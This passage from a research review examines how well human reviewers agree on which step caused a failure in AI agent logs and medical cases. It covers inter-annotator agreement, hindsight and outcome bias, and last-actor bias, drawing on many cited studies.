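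Differences in definition do not fully explain the differences in agreement. *LongRCA Bench* and TrajErrBench both define the faulty step as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, yet they have the lowest and the highest agreement on a named step. Detailed rules did not guarantee agreement either. The students matched in only a quarter of pairs in the practice round, though they followed the same rules. Definition probably matters more for In and colleagues' experts, who decided for themselves how serious a mistake had to be before they flagged it.

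Selection explains about 15 points of the coding figure in TrajErrBench, but it can't explain the 91% for customer service. Even if Qi and colleagues had dropped customer service runs at the same rate as coding runs, restoring the dropped runs would lower agreement only to about 71%.

The effect of the drafts is harder to determine. On the customer-service runs, the three models' drafts matched the final label in 77%, 65% and 53% of cases. Because these shares add up to 195%, at least two drafts must have matched it in at least 47% of runs. A reviewer who sees two models choose the same step is likely to look there first. If that step is a plausible mistake, three reviewers may all accept it without searching for an earlier one. But the drafts and the reviewers may also have agreed because the error was obvious.

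One comparison in the coding runs suggests that reviewers may have followed the drafts. GPT-5.4's drafts matched the final label in 56% of cases, but when Qi and colleagues separately tested how well models find the faulty step, GPT-5.4 matched the same labels in only 10% of runs. The model had the failed tests and the correct specification when it wrote the drafts but not in the separate test. That difference could account for the whole gap, but reviewers moving their labels toward the drafts would also produce a gap.

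The reviewers in TrajErrBench also agreed more often on the step than on the type of error, the reverse of what the hospital and accident studies suggest. On the customer-service runs, pairs of reviewers agreed on the step 91% of the time. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the error arose in planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification. They agreed only 69% of the time on what the error contradicted, such as the task's instructions or something earlier in the log. Agreement followed the same order on the coding runs. The types may be abstract and hard to tell apart. The drafts may also have steered reviewers to a step more strongly than to a type.

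*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how seeing a model's answer affects reviewers' judgments. Reviewers judged runs in which an agent carried out tasks on websites, then judged them again after seeing an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier pointed out a problem they had missed. But agreement between reviewers on whether the agent had succeeded rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%, and agreement on whether it had worked well stayed at 72.8%.

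In that experiment, the verifier's answer changed reviewers' verdicts but did not make them agree much more often. However, the reviewers had already given their own answers and had only two options. A draft could have a much larger effect on a reviewer who sees it before forming a judgment and would otherwise have to search 120 steps. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report agreement among people who worked without drafts, so it is unknown how much of the 91% their reviewers would have reached unaided.

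### Outcomes, conduct and individual errors

People agree better on whether an agent succeeded than on which step made it fail. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, had graduate students in AI judge agents that operate a desktop computer. Two students independently reviewed a sample of runs from each of three agents. They agreed in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, on whether the agent had fully completed the task (kappa 0.77 to 0.88). The students also marked the step that caused each failure, but Hu and colleagues report agreement only on completion.

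Reviewers agree more easily on the outcome than on the faulty step, partly because the evidence for the outcome is usually near the end of the log. In 78% of the failures that Hu and colleagues annotated, the error became apparent at least three steps after the step that caused it, and the median delay was 17 steps. A reviewer can often see that an order is wrong by looking at it, but to find out why, they have to work back to a document that the agent misread much earlier.

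Reviewers can disagree even about whether a run succeeded. Rosset and colleagues asked reviewers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which is debatable when, for example, an agent books the right table through a different website from the one the user named. Their reviewers agreed on 79.6% of 103 runs, with a kappa of 0.57. Verdicts also depend on the standard for success. In AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of expert-labelled runs, human reviewers agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that those reviewers had labelled successful and rejected 8 under their own guidelines.

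Rosset and colleagues also asked whether the agent had worked well in the circumstances. An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it would pass on this question and fail on the outcome. Agreement on this question was 72.8% (kappa 0.45), seven points lower than on the outcome. The gap could be due to chance, with only 103 runs, but it is in the expected direction, and the same people judged the same runs. They gave one verdict on the whole run, which is still much simpler than naming a step.

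Reviewers can also judge whether a particular step is wrong, regardless of its effect on the outcome. Reviewers of mathematical or scientific reasoning do this when they look for the first false step in an argument. Finding that step should be easier than finding the responsible step in an agent's run. The reviewer can check each line against the ones before it and stop at the first that fails, without considering whether someone repaired the error later or imagining how the argument would otherwise have continued. But reviewers can still disagree about whether a tentative idea counts as an error, as they did in the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Agents also explore tentatively, such as by trying a command just to see whether it works.

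Qi and colleagues measured how well people can spot individual errors in agent runs. Three trained computer science undergraduates judged all 1,373 steps in 50 failed runs. They could mark a step as wrong only if they cited specific evidence, such as a violated instruction or a contradicted observation. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.538. All three agreed on 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run. Two reviewers who knew all of these errors but each picked one at random as the cause would match only about 13% of the time in a typical run. Agreement of 40% on much longer runs is therefore well above what reviewers would reach by guessing among the visible mistakes.

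The same three students then judged what had become of 331 of these errors, leaving out the one in each run that the existing labels named as the cause. They had to decide whether the agent had later repaired the error, whether it persisted to the end, or whether it remained but had no effect. Kappa fell to 0.378, even though the students were now judging only errors that all of them had recognised. (Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only when all three students agreed, yet they report a label for all 331 errors, which would imply a kappa of 1. Some of the labels must have come from a later step that they don't describe.)

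Naming the responsible step also depends heavily on judging whether a mistake was repaired or did no harm, because the usual definitions exclude such mistakes. Two reviewers can find the same mistakes in a log and still name different steps because one thinks the agent recovered from the earliest mistake and the other doesn't.

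## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Almost all the reviewers described so far knew how the case had ended. The Ottawa physicians knew the patients had died, and the people who read agent logs knew the agents had failed. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a national review of Dutch patient records, lists this as a limitation, because reviewers who know about a death may find too many adverse events and call too many of them preventable.

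Adding a second reviewer doesn't correct for hindsight bias if both reviewers know the outcome. Suppose a doctor made a sound decision, and 70% of reviewers would call it sound without knowing the outcome. Two reviewers judging independently would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If learning that the patient died reduced the share who call the decision sound to 10%, two reviewers would agree 82% of the time, but usually on the wrong answer.

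### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after the event, that the outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision worse because it ended badly, even when the reviewer estimates the odds correctly. If only one in 200 of the pump's alerts in the morphine case pointed to a real danger, a reviewer with hindsight bias would think the nurse should have seen that this alert was different. A reviewer with outcome bias could accept that figure and still judge the override more harshly than if the man had come to no harm.

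In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending, presented as the true one. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Among English-speaking students, those who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across several events, participants rated the ending they had read as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 11 percentage points on average. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

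Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

Whereas Fischhoff's students had to estimate the odds themselves, Baron and Hershey (1988) stated the odds in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* to isolate outcome bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind such decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the thinking behind this decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

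Baron and Hershey asked eight students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, and one was unsure. Four said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer knows less than the decision-maker did. If a patient dies and the notes are sparse, the doctor may have seen warning signs that nobody wrote down. This argument is weaker when an agent's log contains everything the agent received, because the outcome can then reveal little more about what the agent knew.

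### Experiments with medical reviewers

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and no anaesthetist saw both versions of a case. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers made a temporary injury permanent, and rose by 28 points when they made a permanent injury temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

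The anaesthetists could also answer that the care was impossible to judge. Hugh and Dekker write in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that a severe outcome made the anaesthetists more willing to give a verdict.

More recent experiments have found similar effects. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam to score the diagnostic reasoning in six invented cases in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version of the case and got worse from an undiagnosed clot in the other. Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

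The supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome could decide whether a trainee passed. Supervisors also made 31% more negative comments after a bad outcome (2.35 per case versus 1.80), while the number of positive comments hardly changed. When they scored the cases again after writing their comments, the gap in scores was the same.

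About 97% of the comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result. A reader of this feedback would have had trouble detecting the bias, because the supervisors phrased their extra criticism as objections to particular parts of the diagnosis.

The trainee made the same oversight in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether supervisors were too harsh after bad outcomes or too lenient after good ones. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline by withholding the outcome from a third group. In the study, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judged four cases of acute care that the researchers had chosen to range from excellent to poor.

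In the headache case, where the care was excellent, the outcome made no clear difference to the ratings. The table shows the other three cases. The agreement figures are calculated here from Plaum and colleagues' results. For example, if 84% of physicians call the care adequate, two chosen at random will agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time.

| Case and quality of care | | Ended well | Outcome withheld | Ended badly |
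|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | Rated adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| | Two physicians agree | 79% | 73% | 51% |
| Trauma (below average) | Rated adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| | Two physicians agree | 51% | 57% | 84% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Rated adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| | Two physicians agree | 64% | 85% | 90% |

The bias worked in both directions. A bad outcome nearly halved the share of physicians who accepted the good care for abdominal pain. A good outcome seems to have made some physicians overlook poor care for chest pain. Three times as many rated that care adequate when they knew the outcome as when they didn't. The physicians also showed hindsight bias. Those who knew that the abdominal pain case had ended badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who didn't know.

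A bad outcome made verdicts more critical in every case, but it did not always raise agreement. In the trauma case, most physicians were already critical, so the bad outcome increased agreement. In the abdominal pain case, most approved at first, and the bad outcome split them almost evenly. Agreement rises while accuracy falls only when the care was sound and the outcome turns a large majority against it, which did not happen in any of these cases. The trauma care was below average, so the more uniform verdict may have been more accurate, though the outcome was a poor reason for it.

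Real compensation claims show signs of the same effect. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, summarises a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the researchers in the anaesthetists' experiment. In these claims, pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly on the quality of care when the injury was temporary, and agreed more when it was permanent. The severity of the permanent injuries may have made both reviewers more critical, but those cases may also have contained clearer mistakes.

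Experience does not seem to reduce hindsight bias. Plaum and colleagues found that years of practice made no difference, and in a British survey of 93 clinicians, summarised in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (St Emlyn's), senior doctors were as biased as junior ones. The clinicians rated identical care for a swollen leg as good when the patient recovered and poor when the patient died. They also judged care for a headache more harshly after a death, but not care for chest pain. The Dutch results for those two complaints were the reverse, so the size of the effect must depend on details of the case other than the patient's complaint.

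### From harsher judgments to a different step

These experiments measured how harshly people judged a decision or a course of care. Reviewers were not asked to name the responsible step, and a reviewer who is too harsh can still name the right one. For example, if knowing the outcome made every step look equally worse, the same step would still look worst.

One study comes closer to the task of choosing a responsible step because it asked reviewers to find particular faults. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) gave eight ambiguous cases to physicians with an interest in diagnostic error and asked which cognitive biases had affected the doctor's reasoning. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, but they did not agree on whether biases were present. If reviewers see more apparent errors after a bad outcome,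 they have more steps to choose from and could agree less on which one was responsible.

Fischhoff's experiment suggests how knowing the outcome could change which step reviewers choose, because the ending students read affected which facts they considered relevant. The students all read the same account apart from the ending, and they also rated how relevant each fact in it had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated it 5.78, those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28.

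In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had groups of doctors discuss a psychiatric patient before and after learning how the case ended. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone drew attention to passages about danger to others that they had given less weight before, but they did not change their minds about how they would have managed the patient. These are preliminary results from only ten doctors.

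Once a reviewer knows the outcome, the steps that led to it can look inevitable. In the morphine case, the ambiguous order, the wrong solution and the ignored alert seem to lead straight to intensive care. When the doctor wrote the order, though, the most likely result may have been a phone call from the pharmacist. A reviewer who forgets this may blame the doctor for starting a sequence that could not be stopped. Hindsight can also shift blame to the nurse. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, report that it encourages simple stories with a single cause and tends to place responsibility on the people nearest the outcome. This would add to any effect that the order of events has on blame. Hindsight bias could therefore move the verdict to either an earlier or a later step.

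The point of no return is the definition most vulnerable to this bias, because reviewers who use it must judge when failure became inevitable. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate how inevitable it was, so they will probably put that point too early.

### Hiding the outcome

Warning reviewers about the bias does not work, according to van Sassen and colleagues. A more direct remedy is to withhold the outcome. Hugh and Dekker describe how this could work in lawsuits over a missed fracture or cancer. Someone would mix the disputed X-ray into a stack of routine ones, and the expert would read them all without knowing that any had led to a claim. This rarely happens in practice. When a lawyer sends a single film, the expert already assumes it shows something another radiologist missed.

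With longer records, hiding the outcome from reviewers also means hiding part of the evidence. A patient's chart shows the transfer to intensive care, and an agent's log may contain error messages or a complaint from the user. A reviewer who has to stop reading before these appear can't see whether someone later repaired an earlier mistake. Someone supervising an agent live can't see this either.

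This is a serious problem for naming the responsible step. Reviewers can often tell whether a step was a mistake without knowing the outcome, but they need to know what the failure was to tell whether correcting that step would have prevented it. If the man had instead had an allergic reaction to morphine, the missing strength on the order might not have mattered.

Withholding the outcome may make it much harder to identify which step caused a failure in an agent log. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, GPT-5.4 matched the final label far more often when it had the failed tests and the correct specification, though part of this gap may be due to reviewers following the model's drafts.

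Van Sassen and colleagues argue that completely hiding the outcome from supervisors in everyday teaching is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because supervisors who know the outcome give more specific feedback. Their data only partly support this claim about feedback. Supervisors made more negative comments after a bad outcome, and negative comments were usually specific, but the proportion of specific comments did not depend on the outcome. The experiment did not test whether the additional criticism helped trainees.

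### Judging each step on what was known then

Another approach is to tell reviewers the outcome but require them to judge each decision by the information available at the time. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that this instruction is not enough, because people can't reliably set aside what they know. Revealing the record in stages would be safer. The reviewer would read up to the nurse's override, judge it in writing, and only then read on. At the end, the reviewer would decide which of the recorded mistakes had caused the harm, without changing the earlier judgments. Motavalli and Nestel suggest a similar pause before the outcome in training simulations.

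Motavalli and Nestel recommend that reviewers who already know the ending explain how the same events could have ended differently. In the case of the nurse's override, the alert might have been false, or prompt monitoring might have caught the man's slow breathing. The two describe this method as the only one that has consistently reduced hindsight bias. They advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because the real outcome can seem even more inevitable if people struggle to think of more. But the method may not remove outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students were biased even when they knew the exact odds.

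Judging each step of a 156-step log separately would take about two and a half hours at the pace of In and colleagues' experts on their longer runs. That is roughly four times as long as the LongRCA reviewers typically spent.

Judging steps by what was known at the time can also excuse the step that a developer most needs to find. Suppose an agent copies a price from a normally reliable website, and the price turns out to be wrong. Relying on the site was reasonable, so the reviewer would not call it a mistake. But the failure began there, and the developer may want the agent to check prices against a second site. This approach is better suited to training and accountability than to finding the origin of a fault.

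### Adding cases that ended well

Reviewers who see only failures cannot tell how often the same actions do no harm. Plaum and colleagues therefore favour evaluating cases regardless of outcome. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* partly did this by reviewing a small number of survivors in the same way as the patients who died.

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 morphine infusions that harmed patients and 100 that didn't. Nurses overrode an alert in 60 of the harmful cases and 55 of the harmless ones, while the order omitted the morphine's strength in 40 of the harmful cases and 2 of the harmless ones. The override would then look like normal practice, and the incomplete order would be a much more likely contributing factor. This comparison would not settle which step harmed a particular patient. It also works best with facts that reviewers can count.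 If they must judge whether an action was reasonable, they may be more lenient in cases they know ended well.

Finding similar cases for comparison is difficult. Cooper describes a British enquiry into deaths after surgery that used each surgeon's first operation of the day for comparison. The organisers realised too late that many surgeons schedule their simpler cases first, so they planned to use the most recent operation of each of 15 types instead.

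Comparable successes should be easier to find with software agents, because developers can run the same task many times. Most of the effort is in reviewing the runs. A successful run has no step that caused a failure, so reviewers can use it to help decide what counts as an error, but not to identify which error made another run fail.

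## Blaming the last person to act

Last-actor bias is the tendency to attribute a bad outcome to whoever acted last before it. In the morphine case, that person is the nurse who overrode the pump's alert. The late monitoring came afterwards, but it was an omission rather than an action.

Naming the nurse is not in itself a sign of bias, because a reviewer who looks for the point of no return may have good reason to choose the override. To show bias, researchers have to change only the order of events, or compare the verdicts with a known correct answer.

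### Why the last act stands out

The override is the act closest to the harm, because once the nurse started the infusion, no one had to make another decision before it reached the patient. The doctor's order could do harm only if the pharmacist and the nurse both let it through.

A reviewer can also easily imagine the nurse stopping at the alert instead of overriding it. It is harder to imagine the pharmacy not stocking two strengths of morphine, because the reviewer then has to work out what the doctor would have ordered.

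The records also make reviewers more likely to blame the override. A pump can store the alert, the override and the time of each, next to the nurse's name. The hospital can then interview, retrain or discipline that nurse. The stocking decision may be recorded only in the minutes of a committee whose members have since left.

Good records and a known name are equally reasons to blame the doctor, who signed the order. They give reviewers a reason to blame front-line staff in general, not specifically the last person to act. Only the first two reasons depend on the sequence of events, and psychologists have tested the effect of sequence in experiments.

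### Experiments that favour the later event

Suppose two players each draw a card and win a prize only if the colours match. The first draws black and the second draws red. Either could have made a match by drawing the other colour. But when people imagine how the pair could have won, they tend to change the second card, and they expect the second player to feel guiltier and get more of the blame.

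*Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found a similar preference in stories about sequences of events that ended badly. Participants gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. They also gave higher ratings to intentional actions and to actions whose results were easy to foresee.

In an experiment in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014), two people did the same thing one after the other, and participants tended to pick the later person as the cause. This preference almost disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule, even a rule that had nothing to do with the outcome. If the same holds for hospital reviewers, a pharmacist who had broken an unrelated rule that day might draw some of the blame away from the nurse.

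Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, studied cases in which one person tells another to do harm. In their first experiment, 90 people in Britain read that Adam had instructed Ben to attack a woman, who died of her injuries. The participants' ratings, converted to shares of 100, put more on Ben than on Adam:

| | Ben, who carried out the attack | Adam, who ordered it |
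|---|---|---|
| Cause of the death | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| Blame | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| Punishment deserved | 54.4 | 45.6 |

American and British law generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer, so the participants departed from the legal view.

Ben acted last, but he was also the one who physically hurt the victim, and either fact could explain the result. A second experiment partly separated them. In one version of the story, the woman survived the attack with a damaged leg and later died in a fall caused by the injury, so Ben's attack was no longer the last event. On average across three such stories, the extra event slightly lowered the ratings of both people as causes, but participants still rated the attacker above the instigator. The gap closed in the story of Adam and Ben and remained in the other two, though the experiment was too small to compare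 individual stories reliably.

Intentions mattered more than closeness to the harm. In a third experiment, Cheung and colleagues told 136 participants whether each man had meant the victim to die or only to be hurt. When Adam wanted her dead, participants rated the two men about equally as causes. When he wanted her only "roughed up", 76% gave Ben the maximum score and 33% gave it to Adam.

Nobody in the morphine case meant any harm, so intent cannot make the blame equal, the way it did between Adam and Ben. But the two cases are only loosely comparable, because the doctor never told the nurse to do anything wrong.

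### Experiments that favour the earlier event, or neither

*Relative importance of prior and immediate events* reports the opposite preference. In one experiment, 170 students judged a team in which some members began solving a problem and others finished. In another, 206 students rated the causes of four life events. Both groups considered the earlier causes more important than the later ones. The second experiment showed that this preference appeared only when the earlier event brought about the later one. The preference also appeared only when the events were about equally relevant to the outcome.

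Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that the kind of cause matters as well. In a chain of purely physical events, people tended to choose the most recent one. When a human action came earlier in the chain, they traced the cause back to that action. This would explain why few people would stop at the ordering software in the morphine case, but it doesn't help to choose between the doctor and the nurse, who both acted voluntarily.

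It is unclear what this implies for AI agents. Reviewers who think of the agent as a machine may look for an earlier human action that caused the outcome, such as a badly worded request, while those who think of it as a kind of colleague may look no further than the agent.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) ran the cleanest test of whether order affects blame, in *When contributions make a difference*. They invented a sport in which three athletes perform one after another and each gets a score from 0 to 10. A team needs 15 points to qualify. The 41 participants watched the scores come in and then rated how much each athlete was to blame for a loss. In some teams all three athletes had the same score, so they differed only in order.

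When a team still had a chance before the last athlete performed, the order of performance made almost no difference to blame. The last athlete's blame differed from the average of the other two by 0.11 points on a ten-point scale. When the first two had scored so badly that the team could no longer qualify, the last athlete got about two points less blame for the same score. In a follow-up experiment, participants reduced the blame only if the last athlete had known the contest was already lost.

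The last person to act does not always get more blame. The nurse had no reason to think the harm was already certain.

### What decides which event people choose

*Crediting Causality* offers one explanation for both preferences. People judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given everything that had already happened. For the event in position *k*, this can be written as:

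> credit(*k*) = P(outcome | events 1 to *k*) − P(outcome | events 1 to *k* − 1)

Here P is the probability of the outcome once the listed events have happened. In the card game, the players have a 50% chance of losing before anyone draws. After the first player draws black, the chance is still 50%, because the second card may be either colour. The second card then raises it to 100%, so the second player gets all the credit, although neither card was worse than the other. When the first event makes the rest almost inevitable, as in a row of falling dominoes, the same rule gives nearly all the credit to the first event.

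Under the rule, the nurse's share in the morphine case depends on how the ward normally works. The table gives invented probabilities for two wards. Nurses on the first ward usually stop when the pump gives an alert, while those on the second override nearly every alert.

| After this step | Chance of harm, alerts usually heeded | Added by the step | Chance of harm, alerts usually overridden | Added by the step |
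|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's ambiguous order | 5% | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| Pharmacist releases the stronger solution | 40% | 35 | 75% | 70 |
| Nurse overrides the alert | 80% | 40 | 80% | 5 |
| Monitoring begins late | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |

On the first ward, the nurse's override raised the probability of harm more than any other step. On the second, harm was already likely when the stronger solution left the pharmacy, so the override raised it only a little. The patient's record would look the same in both cases. A reviewer who assumes that nurses normally heed alerts will therefore blame the nurse on the second ward too, because of that mistaken assumption rather than a tendency to blame the last person to act.

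The rule does not fit every judgment. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe a case in which someone is given a lethal dose of poison but dies in a car crash before it takes effect. The crash cannot have raised the chance of death, which was already certain, yet people choose the crash as the cause.

Another explanation is that people judge a cause by imagining how events could have gone differently, and that they more readily imagine changes to recent events than to early ones. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne propose this in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, and tested it on other researchers' data about a package on a conveyor belt. Anna puts the package on the belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package arrives. Participants read the same three actions in four different orders and judged who had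 caused the arrival.

Quillien and colleagues fitted a model that simulates many alternatives, either keeping each event as it happened or drawing it again. The best fit kept the first event unchanged 92% of the time, the second 71% and the third only 17%. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the participants' judgments. A simpler model, in which people add something to the rating of whatever came last, reached 0.81 and failed in one of the four orders. The difference in fit was about one and a half times its margin of error, so the data favour the first model but don't rule out a simple bias towards the latest event.

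People's tendency to imagine recent events going differently can also lead them to pick the earlier event as the cause. In the double overdose, either dose of morphine would have put the man in intensive care. He would have been just as ill without the second dose, so it seems to have made no difference. People do tend to name the earlier event when either would have been enough.

*The blame game* and *Crediting Causality* both report that the order in which people learn about events affects their judgments. In *The blame game*, participants put more blame on the person whose action an account mentioned first, regardless of which action happened first. A reviewer who reads a log from the start sees the earliest error first, but a root cause analysis team works backwards from the harm, so it sees the nurse's override before the doctor's order. If the effect carries over to such reviews, working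 backwards could itself push blame towards the last act.

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. They read short stories or watched simple games and rated every event, whereas a reviewer has to choose one step, often from a long record. A slight preference for blaming the last actor could decide many of those choices, or a clear definition could remove it. The experiments therefore don't show how often last-actor bias changes a reviewer's verdict.

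### Whom hospital investigations name

Hospital investigations offer evidence from real reviewers, though it concerns front-line staff as a group rather than the last person to act. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 Australian reports on the most serious class of incident and sorted every contributing factor by its level in the health system. Some factors belonged to several levels, so 923 factors produced 1,458 classifications. Of these, 47% were at the level of people and 19% at the level of the organisation. The 47% slightly overstates the focus on staff because it includes the patient's condition. Factors that clearly concerned staff or their teamwork made up 39%.

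Other studies have found a similar or greater imbalance. Van Galen, Struik and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards*, used the PRISMA causal-tree method on 49 unplanned intensive care admissions at an Amsterdam hospital. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* covers 211 incidents in Dutch practices, and *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* covers 200 in South Africa.

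| Setting | Causes or factors classified | Staff | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian investigations | 1,458 | 39% to 47% | 19% |
| Amsterdam hospital | 155 | 46% | 3% |
| Dutch general practice | 348 | 51% | 25% |
| South African hospital | 252 | 48% | 9% |

Most of the remaining causes concerned the patient or the disease, except in the Australian reports, where the next largest group was tools and technology.

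These figures may be correct. Front-line staff do most of the work, so they have the most opportunities to make mistakes. Even a complete and fair analysis of the morphine case would list four human causes (the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse and whoever should have started the monitoring), one organisational cause (the stocking decision) and two technical causes (the ordering software and the pump's frequent alerts). Human causes would then make up 57% of the list and organisational causes 14%.

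The Amsterdam study gives direct evidence of front-line lapses. Doctors had ordered regular checks of vital signs for 42 of the 49 patients, and staff carried them out as agreed for only 20. Nurses were also supposed to use a warning score that combines measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure. In the two days before the admissions, staff took 477 sets of measurements and correctly recorded the score for six of them.

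But those same facts point to the organisation. The hospital had introduced the score without a clear protocol, and nurses did not have to calculate it at set times. When staff omit a score 99% of the time, individual forgetfulness is unlikely to be the explanation. The PRISMA classification has an organisational category for this, which van Galen and colleagues illustrate with a ward that seldom takes vital signs because "no one does it". Yet they classified only five of the 155 causes as organisational. An analyst who attributed more of the missed checks to ward culture would have reported a very different balance of causes from the same files.

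Analysts can also classify staff behaviour as an organisational cause. In the Dutch general practices, the organisational causes mostly involved protocols that staff had not followed, which another analyst might well have called human error. Some of the difference between 3% and 25% may therefore come from how analysts classified the causes.

The small number of causes in some reports is a stronger sign that investigators stop too early. In the 300 Australian reports, investigators named an average of 3.1 contributing factors per report. They named none in 70 reports and only factors at the level of people in another 32. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with recent aviation research, in which human factors specialists found 15 or 16 factors per incident. The incidents and methods differed, so missed causes cannot explain the whole gap. In almost every Australian report, the investigators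 said they had looked at the whole system, but only four reports used AcciMap, which sorts causes by level up to the government.

Bowditch and colleagues attribute much of the focus on people to investigators' sources. Investigators rely on staff interviews and documents, where individual actions are easy to find, and seldom observe how a ward normally works. The van Galen team worked only from records. A PRISMA analysis goes back only as far as the objective information does, and in a patient's file that information usually ends with the person who made the entry.

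Remedies can also focus on the individual. *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* examines claims against nurses on a telephone advice line. Health providers responded mainly with measures for the nurse involved, such as coaching or having them listen to their own calls, although weaknesses in the organisation had contributed to some of the errors. A manager can order coaching the same week but needs a budget to hire more staff.

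Yet better-known cases of front-line error often have both human and technical or organisational causes. *Thesis on the causes of unintended events in hospitals*, a summary from the Dutch research institute NIVEL, reports that human causes played a part in more than half of adverse events found in patient records. In a separate set of 1,885 staff reports, most causes were also human, but they often occurred alongside technical or organisational ones. Whether a hospital calls such an event a human error then depends on which cause it puts first.

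None of these studies recorded whether the person named was the last to act. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse would all count as front-line staff, so blaming any of them would add to the same percentage. The field data show that investigations often concentrate on people close to the patient, but not whether they tend to blame the last person to act.

### Where the labels fall in agent logs

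No study has shown last-actor bias in human review of agent logs. The labelling studies described so far did not test for it, and the positions of their labels are poor evidence for or against it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the cause of the failure, without reading the log. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases.

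A program, not a person, chose those labels. It looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result, such as a booking change it could not reverse. Most of the failures had no such action, because the agent had stopped before finishing the job. In those cases, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where it gave up, which is almost always at the end. Of 596 failures they checked in full, only 66 had a step that made success impossible. On failures of that kind, the labels were closer to the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than chance.

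The AI model GPT-4o scored below the last-step rule on the sets where agents mostly gave up, because it tended to choose an earlier root cause. Another model, Mistral-Small-24B, also scored far below the rule, at 41% on one set and 5% on another. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral that the responsible step was the one where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, so at least on the first set it had mostly been using a different definition.

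Labels in other collections fall earlier in the run. In Who&When, where people chose the labels, the labelled step comes on average 46% of the way through the hand-built team's runs and 37% of the way through the automatically assembled teams' runs. Always naming the last step would be right in only 12% of the hand-built team's runs. In a set of coding runs, the labelled step comes on average 59% of the way through.

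These positions don't rule out last-actor bias among the Who&When reviewers. They were told to label the earliest decisive error, which would make the labels earlier even if the reviewers were inclined to blame later steps. A label in the middle of a run can also name the last agent to make a mistake, if the run continued long after that mistake.

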